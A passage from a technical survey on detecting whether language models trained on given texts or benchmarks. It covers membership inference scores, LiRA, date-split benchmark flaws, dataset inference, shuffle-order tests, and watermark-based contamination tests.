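A text that repeats one line fifty times has a low loss, but it compresses to very few bytes, so the division corrects for repetition. It does not correct for text that is predictable from knowledge of English or the world, because zlib only detects repeated strings. If $L$ is an average per token, the score also depends on length, since $z$ grows with the text, so scores are best compared between texts of similar length.

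Min-K% uses only the hardest tokens. With $K$ for the $k$% of tokens that the model found least probable, often 20%, the score is

$$s_{\text{Min-K}}(x)=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K}\log P(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

Most tokens in a text are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on it, so including them makes the average change in loss smaller. In the maple syrup example, training on the sentence lowered the loss by 0.97 nats per token. With $k=25$, only the least probable of the four tokens counts, and training raises the score from −2.30 to −0.36, a difference of 1.95.

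A low probability can also be normal for its position. After "Her name was", every name is improbable. Min-K%++ therefore standardises each log-probability before selecting the lowest values:

$$s_{\text{Min-K++}}(x)=\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K}\frac{\log P(x_i\mid x_{<i})-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. If "maple" and nine other foods each have a probability of 0.1, the log-probability of "maple" equals $\mu_i$ and the numerator is zero. If "maple" has a probability of 0.1 and "pizza" has the other 0.9, the standardised value of "maple" is −3.

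### The likelihood-ratio attack

All these scores still apply one threshold to every text. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, instead estimates what the loss on each particular text would be with and without training on it. The tester trains many reference models on random halves of a large collection, so that about half of them train on any given text $x$. The losses on $x$ then form two groups. The tester fits a normal distribution to each group and compares how well the two distributions explain the loss of the target model:

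$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(L(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(L(x))}$$

Suppose models trained on a text have an average loss of 2.90 on it, models not trained on it average 3.00, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target model's loss is 2.92, the ratio is 3.3, meaning that this loss is 3.3 times as probable if the text was a member. If both groups average 1.50 on another text and have equal standard deviations, the ratio is 1 whatever the target's loss, although a test based on raw loss would have flagged that text as a member.

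The difference between the two averages over training runs is the text's counterfactual memorisation. LiRA accounts for differences in difficulty between texts and for how much the loss on each text varies from run to run, but it cannot remove the overlap between the two distributions. If the two distributions are accurate, no other rule based on the same loss can flag more members at the same false positive rate.

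This precision takes a lot of compute, since every reference model needs its own training run. A version that takes less compute uses only reference models that did not train on the text, and flags the text if the target model's loss on it is unusually low compared with theirs.

### Benchmarks split by date

Researchers proposed at least ten new scores in 2024 alone, according to the review *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024). Most had high reported AUCs, but these were measured on test data with a serious flaw.

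Testing a score requires texts whose membership is known. Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so Shi and colleagues, who introduced Min-K%, used dates to infer it. Their WikiMIA benchmark treats Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. In BookMIA, the members are books that GPT-3 had shown signs of memorising, and the non-members are books first published in 2023 or later. Choosing memorised books would raise the AUC even without a difference in dates, because they may be much easier to detect than a typical book in the training data.

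The dates create a larger problem, because a model that finished training in 2022 has trained on many texts about the events of 2014 and none about those of 2023. It will predict a page about 2014 better than a page about 2023, even if neither page was in its training data. The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to any model.

Meeus and colleagues measured this difference with a classifier that did not use the language model. They trained it on 80% of the texts to distinguish members from non-members by the counts of common words in each text, then tested it on the other 20%.

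| Test data | AUC of word counts alone | AUC first reported for a membership test |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| BookMIA | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Project Gutenberg books | 0.997 | 0.86 |
| arXiv papers | 0.69 | 0.68 |

On WikiMIA, the most useful words were years such as "2014" and "2023". On BookMIA, they included pieces of contractions such as "didn" and "wasn", because the formatting of the texts had changed.

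The Gutenberg and arXiv tests came from earlier work by Meeus and others, who had tried to prevent the problem in the book test by matching the books' original publication years. The classifier succeeded anyway, because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the beginning and end of its files. Removing the first and last tenth of each book lowered the AUC only to 0.89. Even after this trimming, books that went online later had less old formatting and fewer racial slurs.

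Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, independently reached the same conclusion using eight test datasets for text and image models. On WikiMIA, the best published test found 43.2% of members at a 5% false positive rate. A rule that only checked whether a passage mentioned a date from 2023 or later found 52.3%, and a classifier based on word counts found 94.7%. To check that the BookMIA classifier was not just recognising characters' names, they put all of each author's books in either the classifier's training set or its test set. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.80, still far above chance.

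The classifiers had an advantage in these comparisons because they learned from labelled members and non-members, which most membership scores do not. The comparisons also do not prove that the published scores detected only dates. But when word counts alone give an AUC of 0.99, an AUC of 0.74 is not evidence that a test has detected training.

Duan and colleagues (2024) tested how dates affect membership tests. As Das and colleagues describe it, they took arXiv papers from the Pile as members and compared them with papers from progressively later periods. The tests on Pythia models improved as the gap in dates widened. A paper from August 2020 and one from 2022 are both non-members, so the improvement must have come from the change in the texts.

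Narrowing the gap to a month removes most of the difference. Meeus and colleagues compared arXiv papers from the last month before a model's training cutoff with papers from the month after. Word counts now scored only 0.53 at separating the two sets, and the membership tests were close to chance. Some differences remain even over a month. Das and colleagues found that papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain the terms "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", because GPT-4 came out in March and the computer vision conference ICCV had its submission deadline then.

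### Results on random splits

A random split between training and test data avoids the problem, and the Pile has one. Meeus and colleagues used it to test eleven scores on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, including raw loss, the reference and zlib corrections, Min-K% and Min-K%++. Across six kinds of text, the AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.54. Some scores had seemed better than others when tested on dated texts, but on the random split they were almost equally uninformative.

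Membership is hard to infer partly because a held-out file that is nearly identical to a training file counts as a "non-member", although the model has effectively trained on it. Duan and colleagues found that 32.5% of seven-word sequences in the Pile's held-out Wikipedia articles also occurred in its training data, as did 76.9% of those in its held-out GitHub code. They therefore released MIMIR, a version of the split without the most heavily overlapping non-members.

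This filtering can reintroduce the original flaw. With a strict filter, the remaining non-members were unusual texts, and word counts could identify them with AUCs of up to 0.86. With a milder filter, the AUC was close to 0.5 for most sources but still 0.68 for GitHub.

Planted texts avoid both problems. In earlier work, Meeus and others inserted artificial 100-token sequences into the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and kept similar sequences out. These sequences are so odd that copies are unlikely to occur elsewhere.

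| Copies in the training data | AUC of raw loss | AUC with a reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

The reference model clearly helps here, though perhaps more than it would on natural text, because a model from the same Llama 2 family wrote the sequences. Even with a thousand copies of each member in the training data, the better test would rank a non-member above a member 30% of the time.

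### What thousands of reference models could detect

A membership test might fail only because it is weak. To check this, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained the models on random halves of collections of web text, so the members and non-members did not differ in date or source. LiRA used 128 reference models for each target, and doubling the number to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

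With one pass over the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, LiRA performed better than chance at every size but never reached an AUC of 0.7:

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

The irregular pattern has no clear explanation. When all the models were trained on the same 8.3 million texts, membership was easier to infer for larger models, as earlier results on memorisation would suggest.

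The limit of 0.7 is specific to this training recipe. A 140-million-parameter model that trained once on about 1 million texts, a seventh of the optimal amount, reached an AUC of 0.753. Repetition had a similar effect. A 44-million-parameter model had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset. When Hayes and colleagues instead trained it for two passes over half the data, which kept the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. It had been only 0.628 after the first pass over that half, so almost all of the increase came from the second pass. The second pass improved the average ranking of members and non-members, but it brought no clear gain at the very low false positive rates needed for confident accusations.

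LiRA was better at detecting texts from late in training, consistent with the recency effect in Pythia, and longer texts were often easier to detect. But for many training texts, the probability that LiRA flagged them correctly was close to one half, and the outcome could change with the random order of the training data.

A small shift in loss can also reveal that a text was in the training data even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it. Among the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. Given the first 50 tokens of the most easily extracted of these, the model had roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the next 50, so a 90% chance of success would take about 230,000 attempts.

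Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what tests that use less compute can achieve in this setting. This is reasonable to expect but has not been proven. Their version of LiRA uses only the average loss, and a test that uses individual tokens or modifies the model might perform better.

### Newer scores and their test data

Work from 2026 tries both of these approaches. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, subtract part of the model's uncertainty from its loss. With $\ell_i$ for the surprisal of a token and $h_i$ for the entropy of the model's prediction at that position (the surprisal it would expect on average), their score is the mean of

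$$\ell_i-\lambda h_i,\qquad \lambda=0.5$$

over the first occurrence of each distinct token. Lower values suggest membership. The idea resembles Min-K%++, whose $\mu_i$ is the entropy with its sign reversed. Low surprisal counts as stronger evidence where the model was otherwise uncertain, and ignoring repeated tokens removes the advantage of repetitive texts.

The main results come from benchmarks split by date. On WikiMIA, the average AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.68 for the next best score and 0.99 for word counts. On a similar benchmark of Stack Exchange posts, the average was 0.63, while word counts had reached 0.61 in tests by Meeus and colleagues. The average on MIMIR was 0.60, but this included GitHub, where members and non-members are easy to tell apart without a model even in the mildly filtered split.

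A smaller experiment by Ke and colleagues avoids the flaw by randomly dividing 111 recent Wikipedia passages into two groups and training an older model further on one of them. After eight passes over that group, their score identified 20 percentage points more of the training passages than raw loss did at a 5% false positive rate. But that rate allows only two false positives among the 55 passages left out, and few texts in pretraining appear eight times in quick succession.

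Yin and colleagues train a copy of the model with reinforcement learning. They give the copy the beginning of each candidate text and reward continuations that resemble the real ending or one of several decoys. If the original model was trained on a text, the copy should learn to reconstruct that text more easily. This could reveal traces of training that the original model's probabilities do not show.

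Several of the tests again separate members from non-members by date. The method reached 0.78 on BookMIA, 0.92 on arXiv papers with later papers as non-members, and 0.86 on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with 2021 to 2024 problems as members and 2025 problems as non-members. An AUC of 0.98 for detecting a teacher's reasoning in a distilled student has a related weakness, because the members came from one teacher model and the non-members from another. A student that had only picked up its teacher's style would also have produced a high AUC.

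For another set of mathematics problems, Yin and colleagues split the data at random and fine-tuned a model on one half. Their method had an AUC of 0.705, and subtracting the fine-tuned model's loss from the base model's gave 0.703. Their method had a clear advantage only on reworded versions of the problems, with 0.685 against 0.601. It also needs no reference model, which matters when nobody has released a suitable one.

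Fine-tuned models are easier targets in general, because fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset late in training. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at the positions $E$ where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. With $\delta_t$ for the change in the real token's log-probability since before fine-tuning, the score compares the total of the increases with the total of the decreases:

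$$\mathrm{EZ}(x)=\frac{\sum_{t\in E}\max(\delta_t,0)}{\sum_{t\in E}\max(-\delta_t,0)}$$

Where the fine-tuned model predicts the next token correctly, the original model usually did too, so those positions contain little information about fine-tuning. Where it predicts the wrong token, fine-tuning on the text tends to have raised the probability of the actual token, but not enough to make it the top choice.

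Members and non-members came from the same collections, so they did not deliberately differ in date. On Wikipedia text, the test detected 66.3% of members for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 at a 1% false positive rate, while the best earlier method detected 17.5%. Detection depended heavily on how the model was fine-tuned. On news articles, the test detected 82.6% of members after full fine-tuning but 1.5% after LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. These results give no reason to expect similar success on pretraining data.

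### How often a flag is right

A test's error rates do not determine how often its flags are correct. That also depends on the base rate $\pi$, the share of members among the texts tested. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, use the standard formula for precision, the proportion of flags that are right:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

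Suppose someone tests 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 were in the training data, with a true positive rate (TPR) of 5% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. The test flags 50 of the members and 90 of the 9,000 non-members, so only 36% of the 140 flags are correct. It also misses 950 members, so 9.6% of the unflagged texts were in the training data, only slightly less than the 10% among all the texts.

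The table compares this test with one that has the detection rate Ilić's team reported for fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text.

| Base rate | Flags that are right (5% TPR) | Members among unflagged texts (5% TPR) | Flags that are right (66.3% TPR) | Members among unflagged texts (66.3% TPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 49% | 99% | 25% |
| 10% | 36% | 9.6% | 88% | 3.6% |
| 1% | 5% | 1.0% | 40% | 0.3% |

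Published evaluations usually use equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. Hayes and colleagues also used an even split in their experiment, where 713 of the top 1,000 flags were correct. If only a tenth of the texts had been members, about 22% of those flags would have been correct with equally strong evidence.

The formula also assumes that the tester can set the threshold accurately. Evaluators often set it using the target model's scores on texts they already know to be in or out of the training data, which a real tester could not do. Jebreel and colleagues applied LiRA to classifiers of images and shopping records, and set the threshold using the reference models alone. They drew members and non-members from random halves of the same datasets, which avoided the date problem.

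On one set of photographs, with models trained to limit overfitting, a target false positive rate of 0.001% produced an average rate of 0.033%. Precision averaged 91% at a base rate of 10% and 67% at a base rate of 1%, with large differences between target models. When the models had also started from pretrained ones, precision at the 10% base rate fell to 71%. The texts or images flagged by a strict threshold also changed considerably between training runs, although the overall ranking was more stable. Setting a threshold without known members is also difficult for language models, though these percentages do not carry over to them.

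### What a researcher can infer

A flag multiplies the odds of membership by the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate. In the example, the ratio is 5, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 5:9. For the highest-scoring texts in the one-pass experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the ratio was only about 2.5, even with LiRA and full knowledge of how the target model was trained. For pretraining data, a flag on a single text is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, such as a copy of the text in a known part of the training data, but cannot establish by itself that a company used the text. For a fully fine-tuned model, the ratio can be above 60, so a flag can be strong evidence.

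The rates have to come from a random split, on a similar model and similar texts. A researcher who takes them from WikiMIA can't tell whether the ratio reflects training or the dates of the texts.

If a test does not flag a text, that is very little evidence that the text was absent from the training data, unless the test detects most members. It is also weak evidence against contamination in the wider sense, because the model may have trained on a reworded or translated version. Likelihood measurements can still be affected, too. For a single text, the variation between training runs would usually hide a shift as small as the one in the LibriSpeech experiment, but across a whole test set such a shift can still change a ranking.

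## Testing whether a whole dataset was seen

A change in likelihood that is too small to identify in one text can be clear in the average over many. Suppose training on a text raises its log-likelihood by 0.05 nats per token, and the texts in a dataset vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 0.5. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the AUC for a single text is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.05}{0.5\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.53$$

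which is barely better than chance. But the mean of 1,000 texts has a standard error of only $0.5/\sqrt{1000}=0.016$. Training would put it 3.2 standard errors above the clean mean, the value without training on these texts. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times.

This assumes that the tester knows the clean mean. If the tester estimates it from 1,000 other texts, the estimate adds its own error and the gap shrinks to 2.2 standard errors. The other texts must also come from the same distribution. If they are 0.05 nats harder for an unrelated reason, a clean model produces the same gap. Adding texts makes this worse, because with 10,000 on each side the false signal grows to 7 standard errors. The main problem for any test of a whole dataset is therefore finding a fair comparison, since the reliability of the test's false positive rate depends on it.

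### Comparing a dataset with its own shuffles

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the likelihoods a model gives to the same dataset in different orders. A benchmark file usually lists its examples in a fixed order. A model trained on the file was trained to predict each example from the ones before it, so it may give the published order a higher likelihood than other orders.

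The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the dataset. The test also requires the dataset to be exchangeable, meaning that its creators were equally likely to have put its examples in any order. If both conditions hold, the model should not tend to assign the published order a higher likelihood than other orders.

The tester joins the examples into one long text, computes its log-likelihood, and repeats this for $m$ random shuffles. If $b$ of the shuffles score higher than the published order, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme under the null hypothesis) is

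$$\hat p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

If none of 99 shuffles scores above the published order, the p-value is $1/100=0.01$, because under the null hypothesis each of the 100 orders has the same chance of scoring highest. The false positive rate is therefore exact for any model, and the tester doesn't need to know the clean mean.

The drawback is that $m$ shuffles can never give a p-value below $1/(m+1)$, so a p-value of $10^{-11}$ would take about a hundred billion shuffles. A low p-value also requires the published order to have a higher likelihood than nearly all the shuffles, and a model may assign some shuffles a higher likelihood for unrelated reasons, such as duplicate examples ending up side by side.

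Oren and colleagues therefore also propose a sharded version. It cuts the dataset into consecutive blocks, called shards, and shuffles examples only within each shard. For shard $i$ it computes

$$s_i=\log P(\text{published order})-\text{mean of }\log P(\text{shuffled orders})$$

A t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is above zero by more than chance would explain:

$$t=\frac{\bar s}{\mathrm{sd}(s)/\sqrt{\text{number of shards}}}$$

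If the published order scores 2 nats higher on average over 50 shards, and the differences have a standard deviation of 5, then $t=2.83$ and the p-value is about 0.003. (The paper swaps its letters for the number of shards and the number of shuffles between the algorithm and the experiments, so it is safer to go by the words.)

The sharded test's false positive rate is approximate. The test assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution and that there are enough shards for their average to be roughly normal. For datasets of 1,000 examples, 10 to 20 shards worked best. Fewer shards give the t-test too little data, and more shards leave too few examples in each one to shuffle.

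### How many copies the order test needs

To validate the test, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They shuffled ten small test sets, most with about 1,000 examples, to make each one exchangeable, then added them to the training data.

| Copies in the training data | Test sets | p-value, 100 shuffles of the whole set | p-value, sharded test |
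|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.099–0.544 | 0.156–0.478 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.009 | $2\times10^{-11}$ or lower |
| 50–100 | 4 | 0.009 | Zero to machine precision |

A second model was trained on one to seven copies of each set. The test detected some sets with two copies and became fairly reliable at about four. It could not reliably detect a single copy, although one copy was enough to lower the loss in the MATH experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues. A high p-value therefore doesn't show that a likelihood measurement is free of contamination.

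Oren and colleagues also audited four public models: LLaMA 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. Of 28 results on seven benchmarks, the only significant one was for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions (p = 0.001). A standard correction for 28 tests would put the threshold at about 0.002, so even this result is borderline. All four models are now long out of date, and the audit is mainly useful for what it showed about the test.

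### Datasets whose order carries meaning

The test gave false positives on MMLU, which consists of 57 files on different subjects. The audit included a control model, BioMedLM, trained only on biomedical papers. GPT-2 XL could serve as another control because it is older than MMLU. Neither model can have trained on the benchmark, yet both had p-values of practically zero on the European and world history files. This is probably because neighbouring questions quote the same historical passage, which makes the published order easier for any model to predict.

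Oren and colleagues removed the 14 files on which either control failed and combined the p-values for the other 43. The combined p-value was 0.014 for LLaMA 2 and 0.011 for Mistral. They treat these results as only suggestive because choosing files by trial and error invalidates the test's guarantee.

Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024), in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, applied the order test to seven benchmarks and seven models, and it flagged 45 of the 49 combinations. Their threshold of 0.0013 was strict, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But they report no control model and no check that order is meaningless. At least one benchmark, XQuAD, contains several questions about each paragraph, so its order could easily matter. However, an earlier study by some of the same researchers found no contamination by two of these benchmarks in three older models, and a meaningful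 order should have affected those models too. Running the test on a model too old to have trained on the benchmarks would help show whether contamination or meaningful order explains the results.

The test can also miss real contamination. It works only if the model learned the order of the examples, so it fails if a developer shuffles them or trains on each question separately. *STAMP Your Content* raises the related objection that large parts of the dataset must have been in the model's context together during training. Reworded, translated or partial copies can also escape detection, even though they can raise a model's score.

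### Dataset inference

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, use a private set of comparison texts instead. Their example is an author who suspects that a company trained on a published book and who still has unpublished drafts. The procedure has three steps:

1. Divide both the suspect texts and the private texts into two parts, A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in part A, including raw loss, Min-K% and comparisons with reference models. Fit a linear regression that combines the scores to separate suspect texts from private ones.
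3. Apply the fitted combination to part B and use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data than the private texts do.

The method uses a regression because no single score worked on every kind of text. The final test uses separate texts, so overfitting in the regression cannot by itself produce a difference. Maini and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random divisions and combined the p-values as $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. The combined value is never lower than the highest of the ten, so repeating the procedure does not create extra false positives.

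The method distinguished training data from held-out data in all 20 parts of the Pile, using Pythia models, 1,000 texts from each set, and a threshold of 0.1. It produced no false positives when both sets came from the held-out data.

Many of the p-values were surprisingly low, around $10^{-30}$ or less. With 1,000 texts on each side, such a value implies that the combined score separates individual texts with an AUC of about 0.64. Meeus and colleagues found an AUC of at most 0.54 when they tested eleven scores separately on the same kind of random split. Combining 52 scores may account for some of the improvement. But the regression could also be picking up differences between the Pile's training and held-out files that are unrelated to training, such as uneven removal of duplicates. Comparing held-out data with other held-out data would not reveal these differences.

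The false positive rate depends entirely on whether the private texts come from the same distribution as the suspect ones. Unpublished drafts are a doubtful choice because authors had reasons to reject or revise them, so they may differ systematically from the published texts.

### Why a random split can still fail

Even random selection doesn't always prevent false positives. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) randomly divided a single blogger's posts into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on one group and ran dataset inference on the other two, which the model had not trained on. The method wrongly reported contamination every time, with p-values of 0.002 or less.

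They attribute this to small differences in content between the groups. In statistical terms, the random split assigned whole posts, but the t-test treated several passages from each post as independent. Suppose 1,000 passages come equally from 40 posts, and scores within a post have a correlation of 0.2. The true standard error is then $\sqrt{1+24\times0.2}=2.4$ times what the t-test assumes, so an apparent gap of 3.2 standard errors is actually 1.3. A test that counted each post once would be less sensitive, but its false positive rate would be much easier to defend.

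Zhao and colleagues instead generate the comparison texts. GPT-4 paraphrases did not work, because a small classifier could distinguish them from the originals with an AUC of 0.99. They therefore train a generator on half of the suspect snippets, give it the beginnings of the other half, and compare its endings with the real ones.

The generated endings still differ slightly from human writing, so the method trains two classifiers to tell them apart. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the scores improve the classification, the method reports contamination. Its false positive rate depends on the text-only classifier finding every difference unrelated to training. If it misses one, the membership scores may reflect that difference and produce a false positive.

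*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested both forms of dataset inference on four sizes of Pythia at the scale of a typical benchmark, with 2,000 documents from each of four parts of the Pile. It also tested CoDeC, which measures how often a text becomes less likely when another text from the same dataset precedes it.

| Method | Trained sets detected (of 16) | Held-out sets wrongly flagged (of 16) |
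|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference with real held-out texts | 12 | 0 |
| Dataset inference with generated texts | 0 | 4 |
| CoDeC | 16 | 16 |

CoDeC flagged everything, so it could not tell the two splits apart. The generator probably had too little text to learn from. Dataset inference with real held-out texts did well here, but it gave false positives when a benchmark's two splits differed in distribution. Across all experiments, which covered 25 models, the three methods were right in 201 of 335 cases.

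All these methods need the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) works without them by fine-tuning the model on part of the dataset and measuring how much its output changes on the rest.

### Perplexity between two baselines

*Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (Li, 2023) proposes a simpler method, which compares a benchmark's perplexity with that of texts the model has probably trained on and that of texts too new for it to have trained on. The closer the benchmark's perplexity is to that of the first group, the more contamination it suggests.

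Li compared the passages in Wikipedia-based reading comprehension tests with older and newer Wikipedia texts of the same length. For the LLaMA models, the older texts came from Wikipedia in mid-2022 and the newer ones from articles created in June and July 2023. All four models tested had lower perplexity on the benchmark passages than on the newer articles, most clearly the larger models. On XSum, a summarisation test built from BBC news, LLaMA-30B's perplexity was even lower than on the older news articles.

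This method has no guaranteed false positive rate, and Li does not calculate p-values. The two baselines come from different periods, so they have the same flaw as single-text benchmarks split by date. New Wikipedia articles are also likely to cover more obscure subjects than the benchmarks do. The XSum result could mean that XSum was heavily contaminated or that its articles are easier to predict. The comparison is a simple way to look for large effects, but it can't show how much of any difference comes from training.

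### Planting a random choice before publication

Creators of a new dataset can avoid searching for comparison texts by randomly choosing which text to publish. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) explains that, for the test to be sound, the published text must be drawn at random from a known set of candidates, independently of the model. The unpublished candidates then show how the model would respond to the published text if it had never trained on it.

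The nine-digit secret in the experiment by Carlini and colleagues meets this condition. Under the null hypothesis, the secret is equally likely to have any rank among the candidates, so the p-value is its rank divided by the number of candidates, which equals $2^{-\text{exposure}}$. A secret that ranks first among a billion candidates has a p-value of $10^{-9}$. But a random number would be out of place in most benchmarks, so later methods put the random choice in the wording instead.

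*STAMP Your Content* has a language model reword every question several times. The dataset's creator publishes one version and keeps the others private. For question $i$, with $q_i'$ for the public version and $q_{ij}''$ for the $m$ private ones, the test computes

$$d_i=\mathrm{PPL}(q_i')-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathrm{PPL}(q_{ij}'')$$

and uses a t-test to check whether the average difference is below zero. Comparing versions of the same question removes most of the variation in difficulty. It also matters that a machine wrote both sides, because simple word counts can usually distinguish original questions from machine rewordings.

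Each version also carries a watermark. At every position, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the rewording model gives green tokens extra probability. Each version has a different key, which makes the wordings differ more.

In the main experiment, a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters continued training on 6.7 billion tokens that included four benchmarks once each. STAMP detected all four, with p-values from 0.0007 down to $7\times10^{-6}$. Scores for single texts did no better than chance, and without pairing, the result was significant for only one benchmark. STAMP is much more sensitive than the order test, although the contamination here came late in the model's training, when it is often easier to detect.

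### When the key itself causes a false alarm

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang found in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) that STAMP gives too many false positives. They drew 1,000 random sets of keys and ran the test on models that had not trained on any version of the dataset. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the test gave false positives up to 15.8% of the time. Limiting the influence of outliers, as the original method does, further biased the test towards false positives.

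The cause resembles the problem with the blog posts. If all the public versions use the same key, and that key by chance favours words to which the model assigns high probability, the perplexity of every question shifts in the same direction, but the t-test treats these shifts as independent evidence. Randomly choosing the public version separately for each question should largely solve this, and STAMP's design allows different keys for different documents.

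Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, use the same kind of watermark but test for it directly. They give the model the watermarked questions and count how often its top prediction for the next token is green. If the model has not trained on the questions, its top prediction should be green half the time. The secret key determines which tokens are green, and the model predicts each token before the watermark at that position can influence the prediction. For such a model, the count therefore follows a binomial distribution, provided the test scores each combination of preceding tokens and prediction only once.

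They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and inserted a number of batches containing all the questions from three benchmarks.

| Contaminated batches | ARC-Easy: p-value (accuracy gain) | ARC-Challenge: p-value (accuracy gain) | MMLU subset: p-value (accuracy gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3 points) | 0.06 (+3.1) | $2\times10^{-6}$ (+5.1) |
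| 8 | $3\times10^{-6}$ (+9.5) | $3\times10^{-5}$ (+9.9) | below $10^{-12}$ (+10.2) |
| 16 | below $10^{-12}$ (+18.2) | below $10^{-12}$ (+24.9) | below $10^{-12}$ (+23.5) |

The bias behind these p-values is small. After 16 contaminated batches, 53% of the predictions on ARC-Easy were green instead of 50%, but over 47,000 tokens that difference is 13 standard errors. ARC-Challenge had the fewest tokens and was the hardest to detect, so p-values can be used to compare the amount of contamination only between benchmarks of similar size.

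Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is uncontaminated. That probability also depends on the base rate of contamination, as it does for a flag on a single text.

Their test also loses power if the suspect model uses a different tokenizer, and a developer can evade it by rewording the questions or training only on the answers.

Huang and colleagues designed a test that needs only the text a model generates. They choose 250 pairs of common words at random as a secret key and have a language model edit the dataset's questions so that the two words in each pair appear together more often. They then ask the suspect model to write 20,000 questions and check which word pairs appear together more often than in the original dataset. If the model has not trained on the edited questions, the secret pairs should be no more likely than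 other pairs to show this increase.

Suppose there are 100,000 possible pairs, and 2,000 of them occur together unusually often in the model's output. About 5 of the 250 secret pairs should be among those 2,000 by chance. The hypergeometric distribution gives the exact probability of finding 12 or more, which is about 0.005. The guarantee on false positives relies only on the random choice of pairs, so it holds for any model, even if the generated questions are not independent. In a check with 1,000 random keys on clean models, the false positive rate generally stayed at or below the nominal level.

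The test detected contamination in 58 of 60 fine-tuned models at a threshold of 0.05. When the watermarked questions made up only 0.7% of the fine-tuning tokens, it still detected contamination in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters but not in those with 2 and 3 billion. Fine-tuning made three passes over the data. Huang and colleagues have not tested the method on pretraining, where a benchmark would be a far smaller share of the text. Like the other planted tests, it cannot be used on benchmarks that are already public.

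## Choosing text the model has not seen

Researchers can try to score a model only on text it has not trained on, instead of testing for contamination afterwards. They can search the training data for copies of the text, use text published after the training cutoff, or train their own model on data that exclude the text.

### Searching the training data for copies

The usual search looks for shared n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. The sequences need to be long because unrelated documents often share three words in a row but rarely thirteen. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) lowercased all text, stripped the punctuation and looked for 13-word sequences that occurred in both a benchmark and the training data. They deleted each match along with a 200-character window around it, splitting the document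 into pieces. They discarded pieces shorter than 200 characters, and dropped the whole document if it split into more than ten pieces. At first they had dropped every document with a match, but that could remove an entire book because a Wikipedia article in a test set quoted one line of it.

Brown and colleagues tried to filter test text out of GPT-3's training data, but a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Four language modelling tests based on Wikipedia remained almost entirely in the training data, so Brown and colleagues did not report results on them. Their main perplexity test was the Penn Treebank, a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles from 1989.

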